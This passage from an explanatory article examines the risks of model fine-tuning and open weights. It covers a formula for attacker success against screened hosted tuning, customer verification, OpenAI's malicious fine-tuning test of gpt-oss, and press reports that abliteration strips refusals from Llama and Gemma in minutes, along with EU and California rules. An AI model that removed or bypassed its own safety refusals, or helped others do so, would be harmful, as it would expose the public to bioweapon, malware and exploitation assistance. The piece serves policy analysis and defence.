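Suppose attackers succeed 50% of the time with the open model, and the provider stops half of all attacks on its hosted model, roughly the best detection rate that Egler and colleagues achieved with their auditing agent. If attackers who are stopped use the open model instead, offering the hosted model for fine-tuning raises their overall success rate by 5 percentage points when the hosted model succeeds 60% of the time, and by 20 points when it succeeds 90% of the time. In the second case, the provider would have to stop 90% of attacks to reduce the increase to 4 points.

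The formula leaves out any penalty for being caught, and real help is not a single percentage, but it separates two objections that people tend to confuse. The first factor depends on screening, which is weak. The second is the model's lead over what anyone can download, which is largest on the day a frontier model comes out. This lead probably matters most in cybersecurity at present. In 2026, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR carried by WXXI News, described closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as starting to be good at writing code to exploit software flaws as well as finding them. It also cited an estimate from the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

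If that estimate is right, letting customers tune a year-old model adds little danger. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, so ending its tuning in 2027 would remove little risk, which is another reason not to read the wind-down as a safety measure. Letting anyone tune a new flagship would add much more risk, and OpenAI says the benefit of tuning to customers has been shrinking.

### Verified customers and staged access

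Providers have mostly chosen to offer fine-tuning of their most capable models but restrict who can use it. OpenAI verified organizations before letting them fine-tune o4-mini and let only dozens of customers fine-tune GPT-5. In May 2026, Microsoft listed reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 as "gated GA", meaning the product was finished but customers needed approval to use it.

Limiting fine-tuning to approved customers makes it practical for people to review the jobs. Reading 100,000 jobs at 15 minutes each takes 25,000 hours. Fifty approved customers who run 20 jobs apiece produce 1,000 jobs, which take 250 hours to read, so a small team could review every one and ask about anything odd. Verification also adds the penalty for attackers that is missing from the formula above, because a banned customer can't simply return under a new email address.

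Approving customers does not prevent accidents. A hospital or bank can pass every identity check and still upload data that weakens the model's refusals, so approved customers' models need the same tests and repairs as anyone else's. Approval also doesn't stop attackers who use stolen accounts. Approval systems favor customers the provider already knows, so small businesses, academics and foreign researchers tend to do badly under them.

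Providers can also restrict particular fine-tuning methods. OpenAI offered reinforcement fine-tuning only to verified customers, which is sensible because it was the stronger attack in tests by Feng and colleagues and is harder to screen. More simply, providers could delay fine-tuning of a model until open models have caught up with it. No provider appears to have announced this as a policy, but OpenAI's customers got something close to it in 2026.

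### Testing gpt-oss before release

A developer that publishes its weights gives up all of these controls. OpenAI faced this decision in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company took the role of an attacker before release, using a procedure called malicious fine-tuning.

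Besides removing refusals, the researchers trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, letting it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as an agent that writes and runs code to solve capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string.

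They then compared the result with OpenAI's o3, a closed reasoning model, and with open models from other developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, which itself fell below "High" in both fields. "High" is the level at which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards before release. Compared with the open models, gpt-oss might raise biological capability slightly, but it didn't substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish the model.

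This is a much better test than most developers have reported. It measures what an attacker could achieve with OpenAI's training software and staff, and few attackers have either. Shallow refusals are also unlikely to skew its results, because the researchers deliberately removed refusals.

The comparison with other open models is the weak point because small increases add up. If every new model is allowed to be 5% more capable than the best one available, ten releases could raise capability by 63%. The comparison with o3 avoids that problem because the "High" threshold is fixed, but o3 ran on OpenAI's servers, where the company could monitor its use. OpenAI also evaluated its own model, and only at one point in time. Better tools for agents may get more out of the same weights years later.

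OpenAI also filtered dangerous material out of the models' training data. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago's business school, argues that this could make a model too naive to tell when someone is using it maliciously. That objection applies mostly to copies that still refuse harmful requests. If a model's refusals have been removed, recognizing malice doesn't prevent misuse, but lacking dangerous knowledge might.

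### Modified open models in circulation

In May 2026, The Irish Times published a Financial Times investigation, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Financial Times journalists used a free program to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. With Alice, an AI security company, they tested modified models, which answered requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation that the original models are trained to refuse.

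The program's developer told the newspaper that people had made more than 3,500 modified models with it and downloaded them 13 million times. He also said he had modified Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and downloads don't measure the number of users. NPR's count, which is easier to check, found over 6,000 abliterated models in 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, compared with about 600 in 2024. Abliterated models outnumber models modified by other methods on that site, according to NCITE, a counterterrorism research center at the University of Nebraska at Omaha.

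How much harm this has done is much less clear, because the models run on private computers, where nobody else sees the requests. NPR found scattered cases. Accounts on X reported making pornography, someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have researched explosives, and a cybercrime forum user recommended the modifying software to another who wanted help with scam calls. Samuel Hunter of NCITE worries less about the information modified models provide than about the cheerful encouragement some of them give to people planning violence.

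Uncensored models also have legitimate uses. Security researchers need models that will discuss attacks, and police may want to simulate one. The program's developer argues that a few companies should not decide what everyone else may ask, and that unrestricted models would entrench the powerful if no one else had them. Wanting an uncensored model is therefore poor evidence of bad intent, which limits what Hugging Face could achieve by removing such models. The developer says he is already preparing for their removal.

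The press findings make it harder for hosted services to claim that refusing a customer prevents misuse of an ordinary model. But they also show how quickly modified versions of a frontier model would spread if its weights became public.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, and someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens when the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out how much computation that was, the line is one third of 10²³ operations, the threshold for a general-purpose model, or one third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk. The modifier's duties cover only the modification, such as documenting the new training data.

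Almost nobody who removes a model's refusals does enough training to come near the one-third threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so a third is about 5 trillion. An attack that trains on 100 examples of 500 tokens each, repeated five times, uses 250,000 tokens, or one 20-millionth of that. Abliteration involves no training. The rule was written to spare ordinary businesses a developer's paperwork, and it does that well. But it measures the amount of training, and a model's safety can change greatly with little or none.

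The original developer has more obligations. Under the AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must test them adversarially and reduce the risks they find, even if they publish the weights. California's SB 1047 would have gone further by keeping a developer responsible for a modified copy of its model until someone else spent at least $10 million fine-tuning it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, which California passed a year later, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. It counts a developer's own later fine-tuning toward the size threshold but doesn't cover outsiders who modify its models.

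Companies write the frameworks themselves. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company assesses its open models before release and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. For open weights, that assessment is of little use unless it covers the model after someone has removed its refusals. Google told the newspaper that abliteration is a known challenge for all open models and that it evaluates its own rigorously before launch. It did not say whether it tests modified copies.

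GitHub, which hosts the program the Financial Times used, bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but permits source code that others could use for that purpose, because it considers such code useful to security researchers.
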